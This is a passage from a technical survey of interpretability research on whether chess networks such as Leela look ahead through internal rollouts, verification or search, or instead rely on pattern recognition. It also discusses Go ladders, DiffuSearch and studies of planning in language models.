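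Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or in a form that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned, because capturing on g6 would open the file to the king. That would help it judge captures on g6 by other pieces too. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle of this continuum, and pointed out that the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in a broad range of positions.

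p.b. accepted that Leela has general components, such as ones that compute whether a bishop can reach a square. But suppose that in the training data no piece ever blocked this type of mate. The network might compute that the bishop can reach h6 and still play the sacrifice, because it has never learned that this fact matters here. A network that looked ahead would get to the position after the rook's check, find that Black can block it, and reject the sacrifice.

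Jenner answered that this kind of generalisation also comes in degrees. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might generalise only to other cases on that square, to the whole h-file, to all rook mates, or even to a rook that traps a queen. p.b. said that the argument needed no sharp boundary, only some networks that clearly rely on pattern recognition and would produce the same experimental results.

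p.b. seems right on that point, and the shared attention heads are compatible with it. They make it unlikely that Leela has a separate detector for every tactic, but a network that recognises patterns by combining general parts would also use its rook heads wherever a rook matters. The most influential head, L12H12, mainly serves one common type of tactic, which fits a specialised pattern at least as well as a general procedure. Jenner later agreed that Leela probably uses most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

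### Features that act as conditions

Researchers have since found features in chess networks that resemble the conditions in p.b.'s account. In the newer Leela network BT4, Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares where an enemy rook or queen threatens to give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. In their sample, 98.3% of the feature's activations fitted this description. The feature concerns a future move, but the network could compute it from the current position by following ranks and files.

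Lin and colleagues also changed one such condition in the position where White can mate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. They took the feature that marks squares the rook defends and copied its activation from g7 to h7. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several features for a queen attack on h7 switched off completely.

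The network therefore uses the fact that h7 is undefended, but look-ahead would need this fact too. BT4's original choice is clearer evidence against look-ahead, because it was a pawn capture instead of the mate, even though calculating a single move would have shown that the game was won.

Other chess networks have similar features. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of a different transformer, describes many features that match tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

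However, a recognisable feature may not determine the move. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a probe could detect whether a piece was pinned, meaning it could not move without exposing its king. Changing the activations along the pin direction altered the network's value prediction, but a control direction, for the broader fact that a king and a long-range piece are in line, had a larger effect. The pin intervention rarely changed the recommended move.

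### The test with composed problems

p.b. also tested Leela directly, by comparing the move it chose with its estimate of the winning chances. Someone who calculates a forced mate learns both which move to play and that the game is won. Before calculating, they may judge the position by general features such as material, and may even think it is lost. Finding the mate overrides that judgement. If Leela chooses a move because it has worked out the mate, its value estimate should jump as well. If it only recognises a promising type of move, it can choose correctly and still give a moderate estimate.

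For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. Composers usually try to make the solution hard to guess, and their positions differ from those in ordinary games, so p.b. expected any failure to generalise to be easier to see. p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with the engine Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White has an overwhelming advantage and the only difficulty is finding the fastest win, which Leela was not trained to do. p.b. therefore kept the 1,895 problems with just one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

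Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Overall, it solved deeper mates more often than shorter ones, although a searching program would normally find deeper mates harder. p.b. suggested that the composer of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, which makes that move harder to guess.

The value estimates showed no jump either. Leela gave White a winning chance of about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% in those it missed. Even this gap might come from other differences between the two groups. Across all the solved problems, the average estimate fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, even though White was winning in every problem.

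A mate in two takes three moves, counting Black's reply, which is the depth at which Jenner and colleagues found their main effects. If Leela had reliably worked out those lines, its estimates for mates in two should have been high. But composed mates in two often begin with a quiet move that allows many replies, each with its own mating answer, so they can require much more branching than the forcing puzzles in the original study.

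Jenner objected that the problems may have been too hard for Leela to solve fully. It could have found many first moves partly by luck, because they looked natural, without computing the lines that justified them. To guard against this, the original study discarded puzzles in which a much weaker network found the first move. Jenner predicted that, on p.b.'s problems, the weak network would give the correct move a noticeable probability, Leela would be less confident and often go wrong later in the line, and patching would have smaller effects. p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network, but worried that critics would say the puzzles had been selected because such networks are bad at them. Nobody tested Jenner's predictions during the exchange.

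If Jenner is right, the experiment shows that Leela can find many first moves without calculation, but provides little evidence about how it solves the puzzles in the original study. p.b. at first made the stronger claim that the results rule out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but also conceded that the results are consistent with Leela relying mostly on pattern recognition, with occasional help from look-ahead.

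Suppose Leela estimates a 95% chance of winning when it has seen the mate and 30% when it has not. If it had seen the mate in 15% of the solved problems, its average estimate would be about 40% (0.15 × 95 + 0.85 × 30 ≈ 40). A minority of that size could be hard to notice in the averages.

The comparison also assumes that the value estimate can use whatever leads the network to its move. This is plausible because the move and value outputs share nearly all of the network, but they have different training targets and can disagree. In puzzles where Leela abandons the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues found that its value estimate favoured the position after that move over the position after the move it chose 97% of the time. They had to play each move on the board and run the network again to get these estimates.

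Jenner and colleagues also note that Leela plays better if a program tries every legal move and picks the one with the best resulting value estimate. The extra runs must provide information missing from the policy output of a single pass. They may reveal consequences that the network had not computed, or simply evaluate positions one move further ahead.

### Puzzle scores as evidence

A high puzzle score does not show that a network calculates. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization*, trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on chess positions and their best moves. Tang tested it on 300 mating puzzles, 100 each of mate in one, two and three, and its best version completely solved 74.5% of them. In a separate comparison, it found the first move in 84.7% of mates in one and 82.8% of mates in two. Tang attributes the success of such models largely to pattern matching.

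Like p.b.'s results, these show little sign that the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets deeper. But Tang did not examine the network's activations, and a network that could look three moves ahead might also do about equally well on both. A variant that Tang trained on engine games instead of puzzles got only 2.2% of the positions right. But it had about 240 times fewer training positions, so the difference does not show that training on puzzles is essential.

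### Removing one tactic from training

In the exchange with Jenner, p.b. proposed an experiment that would control what a network can learn. Researchers would train the network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position leads to forced mate. They would remove one tactic from the data for predicting mate but keep it in the data for choosing moves. The network would then learn to play the tactic but not that it ends in mate.

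If the network looks ahead, it can follow the moves it has learned, recognise the final position as mate, and predict the win. If it relies on patterns, p.b. expected it to play the right moves but predict the mate rarely or never.

Jenner expected a narrow tactic to generalise correctly, but was less sure about a broad group such as all back-rank mates, where a rook or queen mates a king trapped on its own edge of the board. Success would be more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because the network might recognise the missing tactic from features the tactic shares with other mates, without following the moves. A failure would be easier to interpret as evidence against general look-ahead, at least if the mate predictor had access to the moves the network had learned.

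An experiment in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) comes close to this, though it concerns replies to check, not mate. They trained models to predict moves in games without any checks, then showed them the first check in new games. These models gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training. So a network can rank replies well in a type of situation missing from its training, which counts against a strict form of p.b.'s view.

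The models were much worse at recognising which replies were legal. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left the checks in the text but removed the replies from the training signal. Their model put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained one.

They then taught one of the models trained on check-free games to answer knight checks, which a player cannot block. Its probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, the same as after extra training on ordinary moves. Training on blocks raised it to 89%.

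A general procedure that tried each move and checked whether the king was still under attack would cover both cases, but the models seem to have learned the two kinds of reply separately. This is evidence for specialised patterns, though in much smaller models than Leela. The evidence also concerns whether a move is legal rather than whether a network can follow a tactic to its end.

### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

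A general look-ahead procedure should work better in new positions than a stock of familiar tactics. The most direct recent evidence comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár's *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best moves without search. They removed from its training data every position in which a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

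The network did only slightly worse on puzzles with these unfamiliar sets of pieces. It found the first move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, and the whole solution in 54.7%, compared with 58.8%. Mészáros and colleagues see this as evidence that it can recombine what it has learned. But an extra queen elsewhere on the board may leave a familiar tactic unchanged, so a network that recognises patterns from a few relevant squares could do equally well.

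The network did far worse on boards with two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights in random places. About 90% of its moves were still legal, so it kept most of its knowledge of the rules, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. Matching the engine is a harsh test here, because many moves may win easily on such boards.

Mészáros and colleagues also held tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture everything. Even so, it won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, though it had never trained for that goal.

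Playing against people and programs on Lichess, it had similar ratings in Chess960 (1571) and standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while human players also lose the benefit of familiar patterns and openings in Chess960. An earlier network with 9 million parameters, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), was rated 2054 in standard blitz chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

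These drops show that the networks depend on familiarity, but they may still look ahead. A network could work through a line correctly and then misjudge the unfamiliar position at the end. It could also look ahead well in tactical positions and still play unfamiliar openings badly.

Results from general language models are even less direct evidence. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested such models on positions with randomly arranged pieces in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. When the models answered with little or no reasoning, they chose illegal moves in more than half of the positions. Leela made no illegal moves and played far better, but it had two seconds of external search per position, so the comparison does not test what its network can do in one pass. Pleiss and colleagues also caution that unfamiliar positions may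 simply be harder.

### Predictions specific to pattern recognition

In Position One of the worked example, suppose a new defender gives the opponent a strong reply to a, so that the line from a now ends at −0.4. The network has seen the defender and the tactic separately in training, but never together. A pattern recogniser that has not learned this exception still plays a, and its activations still indicate a3. Verification and sequential tree search both play b, as long as they recognise the new reply and evaluate the result correctly. A greedy rollout also plays a, but the line it represents changes to include the new reply and the moves after it. To distinguish pattern recognition from a greedy rollout, researchers would therefore have to check whether the represented line changed, as well as which move the network chose.

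Pattern recognition also allows the network to check a pattern's conditions in any order. In the other three methods, the third move depends on the position after the opponent's reply, so changing the represented reply should change the represented third move. A pattern recogniser could store the two separately. The weak effect of patching the reply's square in Leela fits this, but those experiments measured the odds of the first move. A better test would change the represented reply and use a probe to check whether the third move changes too.

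Researchers could also look for details of the future board that don't affect the tactic. For example, after Black's pawn captures the knight on g6, the pawn attacks f5 and h5. A network that plays the moves out on an internal board would represent those new attacks even when they don't affect the mate, while a pattern recogniser would not need to compute them. Finding such details would be strong evidence against pattern recognition. Not finding them would be weaker evidence for it, because a network that looks ahead might keep only what it needs to choose a move.

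## A greedy rollout: one line extended without comparison

If a network does play moves out internally, the simplest way to do it is a greedy rollout. The network takes its likeliest move, works out the resulting position, takes the opponent's likeliest reply there, and carries on until it runs out of layers. If s₀ is the present position and p(m | s) is the probability of move m in position s, then:

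m₁ = the move with the highest p(m | s₀), which leads to position s₁

m₂ = the move with the highest p(m | s₁), which leads to position s₂, and so on

*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) analyses this rule mainly for programs that generate text. The rule takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the length of the line. But it chooses each step without considering later ones, so the result may not be the most likely line overall. In one of the paper's examples, a process in state 1 stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves to state 2, from which it always returns. If p is 0.55, the greedy rule never leaves state 1. Over ten steps, that sequence has a probability of 0.55^10, or about 0.25%, while switching back and forth has a probability of 0.45^5, or about 1.8%.

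In chess, a greedy line can differ from the principal line. But the two should nearly always agree in the Leela puzzles, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a likely move at every step of the line. A greedy rollout using Leela's own probabilities would therefore produce almost exactly the line the probe was meant to detect.

### Forecasts and contributing lines

A greedy rollout could have two roles. In a forecast, the network has already chosen its move, and the line merely follows from it. In a contributing rollout, the end of the line feeds back and makes the network more or less likely to play the first move.

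Patching and the forgotten puzzles both provide evidence against a pure forecast. In Leela, overwriting the third move's square often makes the correct first move much less likely, which would not happen if the first move influenced the line but the line did not influence the first move. In the forgotten puzzles, a probe could often read the continuation of a move that the network had abandoned, whereas a forecast would continue the move that the network plays.

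This does not completely rule out a forecast, because patching overwrites everything on a square. In the knight puzzle, h4 might hold both the condition that decides the move (whether Black can block the rook's check) and a separate record that the rook will land there. The network's choice could depend only on the condition. Changing only the record would settle this. Jenner tried to do so using the probe's direction, but the results were inconclusive.

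Even if the line contributes, the network need not have looked at any other. In the worked example, suppose it adds the value at the end of a's line to a's score (the logarithm of a's first-guess probability) and leaves the scores of b and c alone. In Position One, this multiplies a's weight of 0.6 by e^0.9, which raises its probability from 60% to 79%. In Position Two, it multiplies the weight by e^−0.4, which lowers a's probability to 50%, but b has only 37%, so the network still plays a. An experimenter who erased the end of the line in Position One would see a's probability fall from 79% back to 60%, which would be a real effect of look-ahead even though the network never looked ahead from b or c.

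The result depends on how much weight the network gives the value. If the network multiplied the value by more than about 1.7 before adding it, b would overtake a in Position Two, and the network would in effect be checking one proposal and falling back on a default. But no multiplier would make it play c, because b stays three times as likely as c.

### Why a network might compute an unused forecast

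Research on language models suggests how training could produce a forecast that does not affect the present move, even though computing it seems wasteful. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation for a later token can use activations from earlier ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will be useful later, even though they are irrelevant to the next token. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

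Myopic training helps separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs by stopping errors on later tokens from changing how the model computes earlier activations. The model can still read those activations, but training no longer rewards it for preparing them for later use. The first test was an artificial task. At each step, the model receives a random number x and usually only has to repeat it, but sometimes it must add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. So transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task demands it. In small language models such as GPT-2, however, myopic training did little harm, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important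 in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a feature that is useful at one token can also appear at others where it has no use. They tested this on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model also represents squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the training signal through shared weights had a larger estimated influence (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9) than pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1).

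How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before it outputs a token reveals about later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, the computation mostly carried information about the next few tokens, while in path-finding the information extended much further. This is a correlation, so it cannot show whether the model only predicts later tokens or also uses that prediction to choose the current one.

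Shared weights could explain a forecast in Leela. Leela uses the same layers in every position, so a feature for a future move might be essential in one position and have no effect in another. This would fit Jenner's guess that some look-ahead is always running. Pre-caching from one turn to the next cannot explain the forecast, because each position gets a fresh forward pass without access to activations from earlier passes.

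### The rollout guarantee comes from comparing moves

In reinforcement learning, "rollout" usually refers to a stronger method that compares first moves. The player tries each legal move, lets an existing way of choosing moves (the base policy) play on from there, and then chooses the first move with the best result.

Tesauro and Galperin applied this to backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, posted online in 2025). They had to simulate many games for each candidate move because of the dice, but they note that a game without chance needs only one. A simple network that lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program, played almost evenly with it once it used rollouts. Rollouts also cut a random player's average loss per decision from 0.330 to 0.131 points. Because random continuations involve no skill, that player's whole gain came from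 comparing the first moves.

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result: the rollout player does at least as well as the base policy from every position. The result assumes accurate values. Let Q(s, m) be the value of playing m in position s and then following the base policy, and let V(s) be the value of following the base policy from the start. The base policy's own move is one of the candidates, so:

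highest Q(s, m) over all moves m ≥ Q(s, base policy's move) = V(s)

This result covers one improved move followed by ordinary play. Bertsekas then argues backwards from the last step to show that it still holds when the player repeats the comparison at every turn.

With only one candidate, there is nothing to take the maximum over. A lone greedy rollout computes Q(s, a) for the move the base policy would have played anyway, so it gets the same results as the base policy. In the worked example, it plays a in both positions and averages (0.9 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.25, the same score as the first guess without any rollout. Comparing all three lines selects a in Position One and c in Position Two, for an average of 0.9.

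The full method has conditions too. Bertsekas (2020), in *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm*, shows that rollout does at least as well as its base policy if that policy is consistent, meaning that it continues the same line when restarted partway along one of its own lines. Greedy rules tend to meet this condition. Without it or a weaker substitute, rollout can do worse than the base policy. In a two-player game, the guarantee also requires the opponent to reply as the rollout assumes.

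A network with 15 layers would probably have to stop each line early and estimate the value of the last position. Li and Bertsekas point out that such truncated rollouts don't always beat the greedy rule, although the known failures are artificial and apparently rare. In backgammon, Tesauro and Galperin stopped rollouts after 7 or 11 steps, used a network's estimate of the final position, and still reduced the average loss by a factor of 3.5 to 6.6. So even short, imperfect lines can be very useful to a network that compares them.

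### Go ladders: depth without choice

Go has a natural test of whether a network can follow a long line, because some of its sequences are almost completely forced. Players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In one forced sequence, called a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture with every move, and the defender can only add one more stone to the threatened chain. The chain zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures all of it. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the way, the chain can connect to it and escape.

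Reading a ladder can mean following dozens of moves, but neither side has a real choice along the way, so a greedy rollout would judge the ladder as well as a tree search would. Reading ladders correctly may show that a network looks far ahead, but not that it compares lines.

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program with a similar name to the chess engine. Many Go programs use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero's network has to judge them from the board. In 50 pairs of positions, it gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (Du averaged the logarithms of the probabilities.)

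Du then patched activations from positions with a breaker into runs on the matching positions without one. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

The timing makes it unlikely that this is a compact record of a long rollout. Information can travel at most two points across the board per layer, and Du found that the network evaluates the ladder about as soon as information about the breaker can arrive. A ladder takes four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally. To follow it at that speed, the network would have to simulate about eight successive moves per layer. It could more easily check whether there is a stone on the diagonal.

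Two of Du's other findings suggest that the network uses this shortcut. When Du moved one stone to eliminate the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel apparently registers a possible breaker even when there is no ladder to break. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that had started shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used, probably because players rarely play ladders out in real games. A procedure that followed the moves should depend less on having seen similar ladders. How the network computes channel 118 is still largely unknown, since the 154 components that Du identified as important reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect.

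### A chess system that learns to predict future lines

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chess system, DiffuSearch, to write out a future line. For each training position, they used the engine Stockfish to find the best move, the resulting board, the best reply, the next board, and so on for four moves. DiffuSearch learned to predict this whole sequence using discrete diffusion. It starts with placeholder symbols and replaces them with a prediction over 20 rounds. In each round, it resets its least confident predictions and makes them again. It then plays the first move in the final sequence.

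Ye and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that learned only the next move, with and without an external Monte Carlo tree search of 100 simulations.

| Training games | System | Elo rating in their tournament | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Next move only | 1075 | 3.95% | 22.10% |
| 10,000 | With external tree search | 1186 | 6.85% | 27.34% |
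| 10,000 | DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.49% | 41.31% |
| 100,000 | Next move only | 1467 | 20.83% | 36.58% |
| 100,000 | With external tree search | 1469 | 20.71% | 38.05% |
| 100,000 | DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.46% | 48.66% |

These gains are large, but the tree search is a weak opponent here. It relied on a value network trained on the same few games, and that network played at only about 1030 to 1080 Elo by itself.

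Ye and colleagues call their method implicit search because the system looks into the future without an external search program. The definition of search used here also requires comparing candidate moves by how well each one scores. They explain that fully evaluating a first move would mean adding up the probabilities of all the futures that could follow it, which takes far too much computation. Instead, they generate one sequence to approximate the most probable combination of a first move and a future. This probability is how likely Stockfish would be to play the line, not how well the line turns out. Adding value estimates to the sequence did not improve agreement with Stockfish (40.69%).

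DiffuSearch is not a strict greedy rollout either, because it can revise the first move after predicting later parts of the line. Its design therefore allows the line to influence the choice of move. It might consider several first moves, but Ye and colleagues do not show that it keeps a score for each and picks the best.

Other experiments suggest that the quality of the line matters little. A version trained on futures in which every move after the first was random, but the boards correctly showed the results, reached 39.47% agreement with Stockfish. About 90% of the gain over the next-move network therefore did not require good future moves. When the boards were random too, agreement was only 22.69%. The benefit seems to come mainly from learning how moves change the board.

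The predicted lines were also poor. In the version trained on 10,000 games, the fourth move was Stockfish's choice only 3% of the time, and the board before it followed correctly from the previous move in only 3.3% of cases. With 100,000 games, the boards were almost always consistent, but the fourth move was still Stockfish's choice only 13.85% of the time.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of training on futures from the effect of generating one. Ye and colleagues trained a single model on sequences of one to four moves, so they could choose the length during play. It agreed with Stockfish in 34.71% of positions when it predicted only its own move, and in 38.11% when it also predicted the reply. Longer lines made it slightly worse. A separate model that had never trained on futures reached 23.36%. The two models encode the order of symbols differently, so the comparison is not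 exact, but most of the gain appeared even when the model wrote out no future moves. It may still compute something about the future internally. Writing out a line adds only a few percentage points, and "search" is too strong a word for what these experiments demonstrate.

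## Checking one proposed move and accepting or rejecting it

A greedy rollout plays its first choice however badly the line ends. A network could make better use of the ending by verifying its one proposed move, which means playing it only if the line turns out well and otherwise playing something safe.

### The procedure and its expected gain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose a move p, usually the one with the highest first-guess probability.
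2. Work out where p leads and estimate the outcome, v(p).
3. If v(p) reaches a threshold t, play p.
4. Otherwise play a default move d, without working out where d leads.

Let V(p) and V(d) be the true outcomes of the two moves. When the network accepts p, it does exactly as well as a player who always plays p. Any gain over that player therefore comes from the rejections:

expected gain = (share of positions in which the network rejects p) × (average of V(d) − V(p) over those positions)

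In the worked example, a threshold of 0 makes the network play a in Position One and b in Position Two. If the two positions are equally common, half the time it rejects a and gains 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.25. Always playing a averages 0.25, so verification raises the average to 0.5. Comparing all three lines would average 0.9, but a network that checks only a cannot find c.

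The gain can also be negative. With a threshold of 0.95, the network would reject a in both positions and average only 0.1. Mistakes in the estimate also reduce the gain. A correct rejection gains 0.5 here and a mistaken one loses 0.8, so if the check is wrong in a fraction e of positions, the gain is 0.25 − 0.65e, which is positive when e is below about 38%.

The best threshold is the value that d usually has in positions of this kind. In a search, the network would evaluate d and compare the result with v(p). Here the threshold replaces that evaluation with an average over past positions, which does not depend on where d leads in this one.

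People seem to decide in a similar way under time pressure. In the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of interviews with fire commanders, experienced people recognise the type of situation, think of one plausible action and imagine how it would play out. If the result seems acceptable, they act without considering alternatives. If not, they adjust the action or think of another and imagine that too, instead of falling back on a default they haven't examined.

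When verification rejects a move, the activations should contain a line for that move and none for the move the network plays. In Position Two, they contain the line a, a2, a3, but the network plays b. A greedy rollout, by contrast, plays the first move of the line it represents, and so does a tree search that still holds its best line at the end. The rejected line should also have a low estimated value, since verification rejects a move for that reason.

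### Why a network would evaluate only one line

Jenner described this procedure in the blog post on the findings of Jenner and colleagues, as an example of look-ahead that arguably isn't search. Jenner offered it as a possibility in principle, without evidence that Leela works this way.

One objection is that training would not produce such a network. eggsyntax raised it in the comments on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024), a LessWrong post on whether language models can reason generally. eggsyntax had cited the Leela results as evidence that transformers can search, and another commenter, ChosunOne, pointed out that the experiments follow only one line. eggsyntax replied that search is just look-ahead on several lines, and asked what incentive a network would have to look ahead, if not to compare lines. ChosunOne answered that Leela's network works inside an engine that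 does the searching, so it can usefully learn to recognise strong lines without comparing them. eggsyntax then withdrew the claim that the paper is evidence of search.

The gain formula answers eggsyntax's question more directly. Evaluating one line helps whenever the rejections lead to better moves on average, and in the worked example it doubles the average score. Leela also learns to predict the result of the game, and evaluating how the most likely line ends should improve that prediction even when it doesn't change the move.

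The objection has some force. In the worked example, a network that can evaluate one line would gain much more by evaluating the others, and training should push it to do so if it has enough layers and parameters. Verification is therefore most plausible in a network that has the capacity to evaluate only one line, or in positions where a second line rarely helps.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

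The most relevant evidence comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who read off the move Leela ranks highest after each layer. Each of the 15 layers, which they number 0 to 14, has an attention part that moves information between squares and a feed-forward part that processes each square separately. To get the move at a given layer, they set the outputs of all later parts to zero, kept the rescaling steps that normally follow those parts, and passed the result to the policy output.

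These readings produce recognisable chess. In a tournament where each one always played its top move, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 at layer 5, then changed little until layer 10 (1082). It climbed to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The order of preference among moves also changes a great deal across layers, and up to about layer 12 it correlates little with the final order.

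Sandmann and colleagues used these readings to find the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, whose solutions lead at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They saw the same pattern in four other Leela networks. In three of their examples, the probabilities changed as follows:

| Puzzle | Move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | Correct: queen takes on f1 | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
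| | Played: queen retreats to c8 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | Correct: rook takes on g4 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| | Played: rook checks on f1 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Mate in two by queen sacrifice | Correct: queen takes on b1 | 33.2% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| | Played: pawn advances to b5 | 25.5% | 33.6% | 8.9% | 36.1% |

The correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are mostly forcing. About 77% are checks, 78% are captures, and 87% begin a line in which the player gives up material. The network usually plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

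Some of the earlier preferences may have been right by luck, because an intermediate layer has many chances to favour the correct move and the early layers favour captures in general. In the first example, the queen capture already had 46% after layer 0, long before the layers in which the look-ahead effects appear. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had to show that look-ahead contributed to the solutions.

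They repeated the original look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got the similar but somewhat weaker results described earlier. They then estimated how common look-ahead is, counting it as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

To test whether the earlier preference depended on look-ahead, they took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square in the attention head L12H12 knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. When they also cut the matching link in the head L13H3, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that cut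 one other strong link in each head.

These percentages are minimums because the information can also travel by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead supported the correct move in many forgotten puzzles. But in more than half of the puzzles in this test, the correct move still ranked first after both cuts, so it may not have needed look-ahead.

### A preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, and the feed-forward part then lowers its rank.

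To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and the threats each side makes. For 10,000 positions from computer games, they calculated how much each term would change on average if the network chose its move using a given layer's probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers more strongly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

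They then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. For each term, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions and all squares. They added or subtracted a vector in this direction on every square in one layer while the network solved puzzles. The vector is the same for every puzzle, so it carries no information about any particular solution.

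The most effective change weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. On the set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Changes along random directions helped much less.

This is strong evidence that a general preference for safety can determine the move. It is weaker evidence that the network had worked out the win and then discarded it, because with the same change Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Making the network less cautious helps with puzzles in general, since their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety terms merely stand in for these types of move. Terms that track move types more closely tended to steer better, but three of the four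 safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts.

Leela's training targets would favor the correct move in these puzzles over the safe one. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that generates those targets, it gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%. Leela's preference for safe moves more likely comes from ordinary positions, where caution is usually right, and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

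The external search can correct the mistake. By definition, the network alone solves none of the forgotten puzzles. With a search limited to 8 positions, the engine solves 53.7% of them, and with 2,048 positions it solves 99.1%. A version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 solves 75.3% with 8 positions. But without search, that version solves only 76.7% of the puzzles the full network already solves.

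Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found related behaviour in the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues had examined. When this network fails a puzzle, the correct move is its second choice 71% of the time. Training it further on games it played against itself without search raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. The newly solved puzzles were near misses, in which the original network had given the solution a probability of at least about 5%.

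Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It improved the most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in games. This shows that getting better at finding sharp solutions can make a network worse at chess, which would be expected if caution helps in most positions. The loss need not come from reduced caution, though, because narrow training can harm a network in many ways.

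Lin and colleagues also blame excessive caution for the earlier case in which their network ranks a pawn capture above an immediate mate. The network cannot have rejected the mate because of a bad continuation, since mate ends the game. But the pawn capture also gives check, so this is a less clear example of choosing a quiet move over a forcing one.

### Whether the network is rejecting a line

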